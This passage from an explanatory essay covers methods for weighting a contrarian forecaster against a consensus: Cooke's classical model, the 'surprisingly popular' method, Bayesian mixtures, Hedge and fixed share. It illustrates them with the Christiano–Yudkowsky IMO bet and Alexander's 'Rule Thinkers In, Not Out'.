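In the running record, events followed 15% of the contrarian's calls, which were made at 60%, and 2.5% of the contrarian's other forecasts, which were made at 2%. The consensus was 5% in both cases. No single weight on the contrarian reproduces both rates. A linear pool needs a weight of 0.18 for the calls and 0.83 for the other forecasts, and a log-odds pool needs 0.36 and 0.76. A single weight gives all the contrarian's forecasts equal trust, but the low ones are nearly right and the high ones are four times too high.

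A compromise can still do fairly well. The best linear weight on the contrarian is about 0.19, which gives a Brier score of 0.0453 on the 100 questions. That is close to the 0.0450 from full recalibration and clearly better than the consensus's 0.0475. The compromise is about right when the contrarian calls an event, but it makes too little use of the information when the contrarian doesn't, giving 4.4% for events that happen 2.5% of the time. In the earlier example where protection cost 4, a listener who believed the 4.4% would buy it on all 100 questions and spend 400, while following the calls would cost 280.

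It's better to recalibrate the contrarian's forecast before combining it with the consensus. In the running example, recalibrating does both. The consensus was 5% on every question in the record, so the recalibrated 15% is already the chance of an event when the contrarian says 60% and the consensus says 5%. Averaging it with the consensus would give 10%. That happens to match the cautious estimate from the previous section, which allowed for the possibility that some hits were luck. A listener who averages the cautious 10% with 5% makes the same allowance twice.

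If the consensus on a new question is 20%, the listener can multiply its odds by the call's likelihood ratio of 3.35, which gives 46%. This works only if the other forecasters haven't already taken the contrarian's warning into account. If they raised their forecast from 5% to 20% because they read it, multiplying by the full ratio counts the same evidence twice. Multiplying by the square root of the ratio instead, as a rough allowance for overlap, gives 31%. The listener can't estimate the right allowance from the record, because the consensus never varied, and so has to find out what the other forecasters had read.

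### Cooke's classical model

If experts can answer test questions first, their answers can determine how much weight each expert's forecast gets. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method of this kind, the classical model. Governments and researchers have used it to assess nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

Each expert answers questions from their own field whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a value that it has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The model then calculates two scores:

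- **Calibration** measures how well the true answers fit those percentages. If the observed shares are s₁ to s₄, the expected shares are p₁ to p₄ and there are N questions, the test statistic is 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ). The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, assuming that the questions are unrelated.
- **Information** measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with an even spread over all plausible values.

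Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. The final forecast is a weighted average of the experts' full probability distributions.

Overconfidence sharply lowers an expert's calibration score. Suppose two experts each give 5–95% ranges for 20 questions. For the careful expert, four true answers fall outside the ranges, two at each end, and the other 16 split seven and nine between the middle intervals, for a calibration score of about 0.57. For the bold expert, 12 fall outside, six at each end, for a score of about 0.0000014. Even if the bold expert's information score is three times as high, the careful expert gets about 140,000 times the weight.

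The weights can be very concentrated in practice. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated patients' risk of dying. Only two, both surgical residents, had calibration scores above 0.05, and they received 93% of the weight. Their estimates lowered the pooled risk for every case.

The contrarian in the running example would get almost no weight by this standard, because the chance of three or fewer hits in 20 would be about 1 in 20,000 if the 60% forecasts were well calibrated. The consensus would score well on calibration despite having no discrimination. The classical model gives an overconfident expert less weight, while recalibration corrects the expert's probabilities and keeps the information in them. The classical model therefore suits a panel that includes some well-calibrated experts, but it can discard a badly calibrated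 expert who is the only one with important information.

The evidence that Cooke's weights improve on equal weights is fairly strong. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early comparison in which Cooke's weights did better in 44 of 45 cases, but notes that the forecasts were judged by the score from Cooke's own model. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) ran a harder test on 49 later studies, setting the weights on about 80% of the questions in each study and testing them on the rest. Cooke's weights did better in 42 of the studies, though still by the same model's score. The weighted forecasts scored higher because their ranges were narrower, even though they were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones (0.43 against 0.54 on average).

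Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the experts differed only by chance. They shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study, and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. If so, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. However, these experts answered questions from their own fields, so the result is weak evidence about whether people who predict crashes differ in skill.

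The quality of the weights depends on the quality of the test questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies the method to a panel of AI language models. The panel's accuracy rose from 85.9% with five test questions per subject to 87.4% with fifty.

Questions that share a common cause are less useful for judging a forecaster's calibration. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the example of the same indicator measured in several regions. One surprise can push all the answers the same way and make a well-calibrated expert look badly calibrated. In simulations, the usual test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions contained only as much information as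 11 to 13 unrelated ones. A contrarian's record can mislead for the same reason, as in the earlier example of separate warnings about house prices, banks and shares.

### Pooling sizes and dates

Contrarians also predict how large an event will be or when it will happen. These predictions have no upper limit, so averaging them is riskier than averaging probabilities. If 19 people expect a technology to take 10 years and one expects it to take 1,000, the average is nearly 60 years, which nobody predicted.

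Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that errors this extreme are common among experts. The errors in their single-number forecasts appear to have very fat tails, so extreme errors occur often enough to keep the average from settling down. Adding experts or making the panel more diverse then makes the average worse. When experts give probability distributions instead, larger and more diverse panels are better calibrated. Cooke concludes that analysts should combine the distributions and never average the single numbers.

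In the earlier conference paper, *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), averaging the experts' middle estimates gave a mean error of 1,472 times the true value across 49 panels. Taking the middle of their equally weighted combined distributions reduced the error to 3.8 times the true value, and Cooke's weights reduced it to 2.2. A few forecasts of very small quantities account for much of that gap, because an error of a few units is enormous relative to a true value near zero. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi give a more realistic estimate of the benefit, using a measure that limits the effect of outliers. On that measure, the averaged estimates were 1.46 times as far from the truth as the middle of the equally weighted distributions.

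In one example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true answer was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

Combining distributions also keeps a dissenting view visible. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity is between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure it is between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. A linear pool of the distributions instead puts about half the probability near each expert's range. In the technology example, it would give a middle estimate of 10 years and a 5% chance of a very long wait.

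### Finding a minority that is right

A crowd's answers can sometimes reveal that its majority is wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which it calls "surprisingly popular".

Researchers asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes because it is a large, famous city. The minority who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected most people to get it wrong. The people who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them. As a result, "no" got more votes than people had predicted.

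Prelec and colleagues explain this by supposing that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia weren't the capital and 90% would if it were. Suppose everyone knows these figures and starts with a 70% belief that it is the capital. Treating their own opinion as evidence, they reach these conclusions:

| Own answer | Share of people | Belief that it is the capital | Predicted share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
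| Yes | 60% | 78% | 83% |
| No | 40% | 37% | 71% |
| Average | | 61% | 78% |

Majority voting and averaging the beliefs both give the wrong answer. But people predicted that 78% would say yes and only 60% did, so the surprisingly popular answer is "no". The method works because people aren't sure which situation they are in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%, while the real vote is at one end of that range.

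Across 490 questions about capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. The art questions most resemble a contrarian's forecasts. Expensive works are rare, so experts who didn't recognise a painting tended to assume it was cheap. A typical professional had a 30% chance of putting a $100,000 work in the right price range, but a majority of the professionals rated such works as expensive only 10% of the time. Everyone had used the same base rate, and majority voting counted it once for each person. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by accepting a high price when only about 25% of the panel voted for it.

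The method fails when people's evidence is misleading. If a false rumour persuades more people than people expect, it becomes the surprisingly popular answer. If people can't predict how others will vote and guess an even split, the method becomes more like majority voting. Respondents can also manipulate it by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win, although Prelec and colleagues describe a payment scheme that discourages this.

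The "surprisingly popular" method has further weaknesses for rare events. It produces an answer but not a probability, so a listener can't use it to distinguish a 5% risk from a 15% risk. It is also unstable when the minority is tiny. If people predict that 2 in 100 forecasters will expect a crash and 5 do, "crash" is the surprisingly popular answer, although a difference of three people could easily be chance. The method is more useful for finding out whether some members of a large panel know something the others don't than for judging one famous dissenter.

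### What theory can guarantee

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) studies how badly a combined forecast can do when nobody knows how the forecasters' information overlaps. It measures the worst case as the extra squared error compared with someone who knows everything the forecasters know. If two forecasters' information could be related in any way, no rule can guarantee a smaller extra error than ignoring them both and always saying 50%, for which the extra error can reach 0.25.

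Suppose two people each see a different coin toss, and the event happens if the coins match. Each forecasts 50%, because seeing one coin doesn't help predict whether the two match. Together they have enough information to know the answer, but no formula can recover it from two forecasts of 50%.

The guarantee improves greatly if the forecasters' signals are independent given the true state of affairs. A log-odds pool designed by Chen and colleagues then loses at most 0.0255, and no rule can guarantee a loss below about 0.0234. A listener may therefore gain more by finding out where the contrarian's information came from than by choosing a more sophisticated formula.

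Another solution is to ask the forecasters more questions. Frongillo and colleagues describe experts who are estimating a total. All of them know one part of it, and each also knows a private part. Suppose the shared part is 3 and three experts' private parts are 1, −2 and 4, so the true total is 6. Each expert expects the unknown parts to be zero on average, so they report 4, 1 and 7. A listener can't tell from these reports alone how much is shared. If nothing were shared, the same reports would mean a total of 12.

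The listener now asks one expert what another will say. The expert knows only the shared part of the other's information, so he answers 3. Subtracting 3 from each report gives the private parts, and adding those to the shared 3 gives 6, which is the correct answer.

More complicated patterns of overlap need more questions. In the general version of this model, one well-chosen question per expert is enough to recover everything. With fewer questions, the worst-case error falls in proportion to the number asked, so five questions in total for ten experts remove half of it. The experts must also understand how their information relates to everyone else's, which real forecasters may not. Even so, it would be sensible to ask a contrarian what the other forecasters will say and why. A contrarian who can accurately predict and explain the 5% consensus may have taken account of what the others know,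 while one who expects them to say 40% has misunderstood either the evidence or the other forecasters.

### Learning from combinations of forecasts

A record of several forecasters can contain information that none of them has alone. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two weather forecasters, shown here for 90 days.

| Days | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Days with rain |
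|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 33% | 67% | 20 of 30 |
| 31–60 | 33% | 33% | 0 of 30 |
| 61–90 | 67% | 33% | 20 of 30 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. For each one, it rains on a third of the days when they say 33% and on two-thirds of the days when they say 67%. But when both say 33%, it never rains, and when they disagree, it rains two-thirds of the time. An equal-weight pool of either kind would give 33% when they agree and 50% when they disagree, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

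Tang and Zhang (2026) show in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* that a computer can efficiently build a new calibrated forecaster from combinations like these if the new forecaster may sometimes choose between predictions at random. If it must always give the same prediction in the same circumstances, the problem can be intractable even with two original forecasters.

A listener can use the same idea without advanced mathematics by recording how often events follow each combination of contrarian and consensus forecasts. A contrarian may be worth following when the consensus is 5% but not when it is 40%, because by then everyone has the same information. But every extra combination further divides an already small record, so twenty calls spread over four levels of consensus leave about five in each.

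AI forecasters can answer enough questions to make this kind of learning practical. Peng and colleagues used forecasts from 70 AI systems on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of predictions about real events. They arranged the systems into 16 overlapping groups, with more than 1,000 shared questions in each. They used half of the questions to learn the best weights for pairs of systems, and the other half to test whether two weaker systems combined could match the strongest system in their group.

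In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest system when combined using a linear pool with learned weights. This overstates what a user could expect, because the researchers identified the successful pairs after seeing the test results. Across all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched or beat the strongest system with learned weights, compared with 6% with a simple average. Adding a third, fourth or fifth system didn't consistently help.

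The learned weights didn't have to add up to 1, so the method could correct forecasts that were too high or too low while combining them. Peng and colleagues found that correcting the individual systems' forecasts couldn't generally explain the improvement, so the systems must also have had different information. But the method learned each pair's weights from about 500 or more questions, and 20 calls from a public contrarian are far too few to learn a weight this way.

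## How quickly should a forecaster gain or lose weight?

A listener who follows several forecasters for years needs a way to change their weights as questions resolve. The standard method, the Bayesian mixture, can start from the very first question. Each forecaster begins with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The mixture's forecast is a linear pool whose weights change over time. After each question, the listener multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again:

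new weight = old weight × forecaster's probability for the outcome ÷ mixture's probability for the outcome

This applies Bayes' rule to the forecasters, treating each one's weight as the probability that their numbers are the right ones.

### The Olympiad disagreement

In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly disagreed about how likely an AI was to do well enough by 2025 to earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky "at least 16%". In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano asked Yudkowsky to name a higher number in advance if he wanted more credit for a win, since he would then also lose more if no AI succeeded. After emailing him, Christiano took Yudkowsky's forecast to be exactly 16%.

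If Yudkowsky and Christiano start with equal weights, the mixture's forecast is 12%. If an AI earns gold, Yudkowsky's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.16/0.12, or 67%, and Christiano's falls to 33%. Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's doubles, which Christiano calls one bit of credit. If no AI earns gold, Christiano's relative weight grows by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1, which is an eighth of a bit. One hit for Yudkowsky therefore offsets between seven and eight misses. Over a long series of such questions, the two would stay level if about 12% of the events happened.

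In July 2025, experimental AI systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the exact threshold for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025). The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its system's proofs. The question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, on the play-money prediction site Manifold, was to resolve "yes" if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. It did so on 9 December 2025, and a commenter on Christiano's post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result. Yudkowsky had won his bit, although he had never said that gold was likely.

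Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which his rules normally defined as problem 6. Neither system solved it. Yudkowsky had given no number for that question, so the result didn't change their relative weights. If he had said 8%, Christiano's relative weight would have grown by a factor of only 96/92, or about 1.04.

Christiano didn't think anyone should conclude much from a single question. He had first written that a win should give Yudkowsky twice his own weight. A commenter called this far too strong and suggested factors of about 1.05 for a yes and 1.005 for a no. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote, where he wrote that it would be reasonable not to update much either way. Each man had spent at most a few hours on the question, and Christiano had never worked in the field. They had looked for questions that would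 better test their deeper disagreements about AI but found none.

The result also depended on which problems came up. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was among the three hardest since 2000. A more typical set, with two hard problems instead of one, would have tested the systems' limits better, and they might not have won the medal. The doubling is a fair reward for the better forecast on this question, but it's weak evidence about whose general view of AI is right.

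### The rule applied to the 100 forecasts

The table shows how each kind of outcome changes the contrarian's weight relative to the consensus, first with the contrarian's stated probabilities of 60% and 2%, then with the recalibrated 15% and 2.5%.

| Outcome | Questions | Factor per question, as stated | Factor per question, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call came true | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| False alarm | 17 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
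| Event without a call | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| No event, no call | 78 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| All together | 100 | 1/780 | 7.7 |

If the contrarian's stated probabilities are used without adjustment, the contrarian's weight relative to the other forecaster's falls by a factor of about 780. If the two started with equal weights, the contrarian now has 0.13% of the total. The mixture then gives the contrarian's next call a 5.1% chance of coming true, although such calls have come true 15% of the time. If the probabilities are recalibrated first, the contrarian's relative weight rises by a factor of about 8. The contrarian then has 89% of the total weight, and the mixture's forecast is about 14%.

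The Bayesian mixture weights forecasters by how well their stated numbers fit the outcomes. Like Cooke's weights, it will give an informed but overconfident forecaster almost as little weight as a crank unless the listener corrects the forecasts first. It also doesn't find the best blend of the raw forecasts. A fixed weight of 0.19 on the contrarian would have beaten the consensus by a factor of about 5, but the mixture's weight on the contrarian keeps falling towards zero.

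A listener who isn't sure whether to trust a correction can include the contrarian's forecasts twice, once as stated and once corrected, and let both versions gain or lose weight alongside the consensus. The listener must choose the correction before the questions resolve. The correction behind the factor of 8 came from the same 100 questions, so that figure overstates the gain. The cautious correction to 10% and 3% gives a factor of about 6.

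A single large hit can move the weights more than this whole record did. If the contrarian gives 60% to something the consensus puts at 1 in 1,300, and it happens, the contrarian's weight relative to the consensus grows by a factor of 780, which cancels all the earlier losses. Such a large shift is reasonable only if the consensus forecasters' tiny probabilities are reliable. Tetlock's experts were too sure about what was impossible, so the listener should recalibrate the consensus as well before letting one hit outweigh 100 questions.

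### Gaining and losing money by the same rule

Betting can produce the same weights without anyone calculating them. In a prediction market, a share that pays $1 if an event happens sells for a price m, and traders read m as the event's probability. In terms of this price, the earlier Kelly formula tells a trader who believes in a higher probability p to stake this fraction of their money:

(p − m)/(1 − m)

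Suppose a trader believes an event has probability p and uses the Kelly rule to bet at market price m. The trader's money is multiplied by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't, whether the bet was for or against the event. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) prove in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that if everyone bets this way, the price settles at the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their money. Each trader's money then changes by exactly the same factor as a forecaster's weight in a Bayesian mixture.

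Suppose Christiano and Yudkowsky had each started with 1,000 points and traded only with each other. The price would have settled at 12%, with Yudkowsky staking 45 points and Christiano 333. If the answer was yes, Yudkowsky would have 1,333 points, twice Christiano's 667. If it was no, Christiano would have 1,045, about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 955.

If the contrarian had started with $100,000 in such a market and made full Kelly bets based on all 100 of their stated probabilities, at a market price of 5%, they would have ended with about $128.

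Many gamblers stake only a fraction λ of what the Kelly formula recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as making a full Kelly bet on the belief λp + (1 − λ)m, which blends the gambler's probability p with the market's probability m. With λ at 0.19, the gambler in the running example would have finished with about $509,000. Nobody could have known in advance to choose 0.19, so Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest learning λ by treating oneself and the market as two forecasters in a mixture. A gambler who starts with half the weight on each can lose at most half the money this way. In the example, the weight on the contrarian collapses and the gambler loses almost exactly half, keeping about $50,000, so the method prevents ruin but doesn't find the profitable blend.

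Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online sports contest in which a simple average of everyone's predictions beat 99.7% of the participants, so most people would do well to choose a low λ. Real markets also don't follow the theory exactly, because traders bring money they earned elsewhere and few want to tie it up for years. One person who traded on the Olympiad question in 2022 thought the price was a bargain but complained about having money tied up for so long.

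### Hedge, fixed share and specialists

Computer scientists have studied how to combine forecasters without assuming anything about how events come about. They measure regret, which is the combined forecast's total loss minus that of the best forecaster in hindsight. For the Bayesian mixture under the log score, regret cannot exceed ln(1/w), where w is the best forecaster's starting weight. If N forecasters start with equal weights, the limit is ln N, however many questions there are. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, note that no method can guarantee a lower limit.

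A sceptical listener can therefore include a contrarian while adding very little to the total penalty. If the contrarian starts with 1% of the weight and the consensus with 99%, the mixture's total log penalty can exceed the consensus's by at most 0.01. It can exceed the contrarian's by at most 4.6, even if the contrarian turns out to be far better.

*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1995) introduced Hedge, which extends the idea to other kinds of loss, such as the money an adviser's recommendation costs. Hedge multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate. With the log score and η = 1, this is the Bayesian mixture. A smaller η makes the weights change more slowly. The commenter who wanted to replace Christiano's factor of 2 with 1.05 was in effect proposing an η of about 0.07.

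Arora, Hazan and Kale, in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, give a guarantee for a close relative of Hedge that multiplies each weight by (1 − ε)^loss. If every loss is between 0 and 1 and there are n advisers, the learner's expected total loss is at most:

(1 + ε) × best adviser's loss + (ln n)/ε

The guarantee is weak on a short record. Suppose there are 20 advisers and the best of them loses 10 points over 100 decisions. With ε at 0.1, the learner is guaranteed to lose at most 41 points. With ε at 0.5, the limit is 21, still about twice the best adviser's loss.

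Under the Bayesian mixture or Hedge, a forecaster with a long bad record may need an equally long good one to recover. Anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens drops to zero weight under the mixture and can never return. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, developed fixed share for situations in which different experts are best at different times. After each ordinary update, every expert gives a fraction α of their weight to the others in equal parts. If an expert's weight after the ordinary update is w, the new weight is:

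α/(N − 1) + (1 − αN/(N − 1)) × w

No expert's weight can then fall below α/(N − 1), which is 1% with two experts and α at 1%. Suppose a contrarian at that floor gives 60% to two events in a row that the consensus puts at 5%, and both happen. The contrarian's weight rises to about 61%. Under the plain mixture, the same two hits would raise it from 0.13% to 16%. If the contrarian had built up a second record as bad as the first before those hits, its weight would rise only to 0.02%.

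Adamskiy and colleagues explain why fixed share lets a forecaster regain weight. They treat each forecaster as a series of copies, one that starts forecasting at question 1, another at question 2, and so on. Weighting all the copies by their results gives exactly the fixed-share forecasts, with a sharing rate that depends on each new copy's starting weight. If a forecaster improves at question 60, the copy that started there has no earlier failures to make up for.

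This flexibility can increase regret when the same expert is best throughout. With two experts, 100 questions and α at 1%, regret can then reach 1.7, compared with 0.7 for the plain mixture. Measured against the best sequence that switches experts once, regret can reach 6.3. That is nearly as large as the 6.7 difference in total log penalty between the contrarian and the consensus over the 100 questions, so a record of that length gives little protection against changing one's mind at the wrong time.

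The third method suits forecasters who answer only some questions. Freund, Schapire and colleagues call them specialists in *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (1997). One use is sorting news articles by topic, where each word acts as a specialist that predicts only when it appears in the article. The learner averages the forecasts of the specialists who answer a question, then updates only their weights, keeping their combined weight the same. If all N specialists start with equal weight, the learner's regret towards each one is at most ln N, counting only the questions that specialist answered.

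For a source that speaks rarely, the specialist method is the best of these, provided the listener recalibrates the forecasts first. Fixed share can work badly here because it moves the weights towards equality on every question, even those that provide no evidence. With two forecasters and α at 1%, half the gap between their weights disappears after about 34 such questions, so a discredited pundit could regain influence by making no forecasts. A listener who wants to allow for a recovery should share weight only on the questions that the source answers.

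The specialist method ignores any information in a forecaster's silence. In the running example, the recalibrated contrarian gains a factor of about 4 on the 20 calls and another 1.9 on the 80 other questions. If the listener knows that the contrarian considered a question and chose not to make a call, it's better to enter 2.5% than to treat the contrarian as asleep. With a newspaper columnist, the listener usually can't know this.

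### When questions are few or share a cause

If calls have a 15% chance of coming true and the consensus gives them 5%, a recalibrated contrarian needs about 33 calls, on average, to gain a factor of 10 in weight. The contrarian still has a one-in-four chance of gaining no weight over 33 calls. Disagreements as mild as the one over the Olympiad take longer. If Yudkowsky's 16% were exactly right for a whole series of such questions, he would need about 67 of them, on average, to gain a factor of 10. Christiano would need about 82 if his 8% were right.

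With so few results, the starting weights matter more than the updates. If one listener gives a contrarian a starting weight of 1% and another gives 30%, they will still disagree after ten calls, and they can't use any of the guarantees to work out which weight was sensible. For that, they need a separate estimate of how common skill is among people who make such predictions.

Linked questions cause a different problem, because they can count one forecast several times. Suppose the contrarian gives each of ten banks a 60% chance of failing in the same crisis, while the consensus gives each 5%. If the crisis doesn't come, all ten survive, and the contrarian's relative weight falls by a factor of about 5,700. But the ten forecasts were arguably just one, and a single false alarm would have reduced the weight by a factor of only 2.4. If the crisis does come, the contrarian gains far too much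 weight for the same reason.

As Arora and colleagues stress, their guarantee holds even when events are arbitrarily correlated. But it means only that the learner won't do much worse than the best adviser did on those events, not that this adviser has any skill. Such guarantees also assume that the learner sees each outcome before making the next forecast. If the ten bank forecasts are all open at once, the learner can't use the first result to adjust the weights for the other nine.

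The listener can safely multiply the factors if the forecasters update as they go. After one bank fails, everyone should raise their forecasts for the others, so the contrarian will gain less weight from later failures. When the forecasts were all made in advance, the listener should group the linked ones and count each group roughly as one question. If the contrarian's three hits all came from one crash, they would multiply the recalibrated version's weight by 3 instead of 27. Its total gain, a factor of about 8, would become a slight loss unless some of the 17 false alarms were also linked.

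## Should original thinkers be trusted for ideas but not for probabilities?

All the methods so far judge forecasters by how well their probabilities fit events. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, argues that people who produce new ideas deserve a different test. In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (Alexander, 2019), he imagines a box that prints a scientific hypothesis at the press of a button. Half of its hypotheses are false, and the other half are true and as important as relativity. He thinks the box would be the most valuable object in the world, and probably would be even if only 1% of its hypotheses were true, because scientists could test them and discard the false ones.

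Alexander thinks of geniuses as boxes of this kind. Isaac Newton worked out the law of gravity and also searched for codes in the Bible. Lynn Margulis showed that the energy-producing parts of our cells descend from bacteria, but she also doubted that HIV causes AIDS. In Alexander's view, the habit of seeing patterns that others don't produces both the good ideas and the bad ones. Physicists used Newton's law of gravity and ignored his Bible codes. Alexander therefore recommends "positive selection", in which one excellent idea makes a thinker worth reading and the bad ones don't disqualify them.

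### What the argument needs

Alexander assumes that original ideas are scarcer than the ability to judge them. This is plausible in physics, where many people could have tested relativity but very few could have invented it. But an individual reader also has to be able to recognise a bad idea, with reasonable effort, before anyone acts on it.

Suppose one in 100 of a thinker's ideas is good. A reader accepts 90% of the good ideas and mistakenly accepts 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, this reader accepts 9 good ones and about 50 bad ones, so only about 15% of the accepted ideas are good. If half of the thinker's ideas were good, the figure would be about 95%. The less reliable the thinker, the better the reader's judgment has to be. To reach 90% with the first thinker, the reader could accept only about one in every 1,000 bad ideas.

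Checking can also take a long time. A commenter on *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* had spent tens of hours checking just some of one scholar's work, in areas close to the commenter's own speciality. The same commenter doubted that mistakes would be easy to spot, since a thinker who is obviously wrong half the time is probably wrong in subtler ways much of the rest of the time. Others suggested leaving the work to a few "angel investors", who would examine strange ideas closely so that everyone else could wait for the results. Alexander's argument fits almost perfectly when a computer can do the checking. One commenter gave the example of FunSearch, a Google system in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator rejects the ones that don't work.

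Anna Salamon, who helped found an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, wrote in the same discussion that she had often used Alexander's argument and regretted it. She said that a thinker with good ideas may also mislead people, and that a group that shares what it knows can detect this more easily than each listener can alone. Alexander mostly agreed. He had been thinking of books, and he accepted that charisma makes bad ideas harder to reject in person. Salamon later partly changed her mind and decided that communities should share information about a thinker but shouldn't discourage people from listening.

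The essay already contains some important exceptions. Alexander advises readers to choose a writer who reliably represents the conventional view if they can't tell when people are wrong. He also accepts that if someone's first 99 ideas were stupid, a hundredth that looks good is more likely to have a hidden flaw.

Alexander gives us a good reason to read a contrarian's arguments, but he doesn't show that we should believe their probabilities. Anyone with the right training can examine a proposed law of gravity, but with a "60% chance of a crash by December", we can only examine the reasons behind it. The outcome will be only weak evidence of whether 60% was right, and a listener who has to decide before December must take the number on trust.

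### Do more attempts bring more hits?

Research on creative careers supports part of Alexander's case. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed the equal-odds rule, which holds that a person's number of successful works rises in proportion to the number of works they produce. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write it as:

H = ρT + u

H is the number of hits, T is the total output, ρ is the average hit rate and u allows for differences between people. The rule also implies that prolific people have the same average hit rate as others.

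Forthmann and Dumas tested the rule on 50 eminent American neurosurgeons. Those who wrote more papers as first author tended to receive more citations, with a correlation of 0.61, and the data broadly fitted the rule. But the model worked best when it let each surgeon have a different hit rate, and six surgeons had clearly higher rates than nearly all the others. One surgeon whom an earlier study had ranked among the ten most creative had one of the lowest hit rates of the 50, although he was among the most published. The sample leaves out surgeons who published a great deal but never became eminent.

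Other studies complicate the rule. *Not Quite Equal Odds* (2019) found that the link between how many ideas people have and how good those ideas are depends on their openness to experience, a personality trait. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that scientists' most influential papers came at random points in their careers, except among academics on the path to a permanent post. Repeated hits don't necessarily show talent, either. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that they could also arise if scientists copy one another's citations, especially citations of authors who are already famous.

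Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, gives a formula that suggests why originality and reliability so often come apart. He defines the creativity of an idea as:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is how readily the idea came to mind, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With p at 0.2, u at 0.8 and v at 0.5, creativity is 0.32. Raising v to 0.9, which means the thinker was nearly sure the idea would work, lowers creativity to about 0.06. Simonton's definition therefore implies that highly creative people can't know in advance which of their ideas will succeed, so they need a separate step to test them. He hasn't measured this here, but it's still a good reason not to treat an inventor's confidence as evidence for the invention.

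Equal odds would mean that a forecaster can become famous by making many predictions without becoming more accurate. If the contrarian in the running example answered 200 similar questions instead of 100, we would expect about six hits instead of three, along with 34 false alarms. The extra hits would make the contrarian more famous, but the next call would still have a 15% chance of coming true. The contrarian couldn't keep that rate just by making more calls on the original 100 questions, since calling the other 80 as well would add two hits and 78 false alarms.

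Failures also matter more in forecasting than in science. Scientists lose little by ignoring a weak paper, but people may pay for precautions each time they believe a false alarm.

### Garfinkel and Ngo on Yudkowsky

These questions came up in a 2022 dispute about Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher from the Olympiad disagreement. Yudkowsky had begun to write as if AI were virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many of them gave Yudkowsky's opinions great weight.

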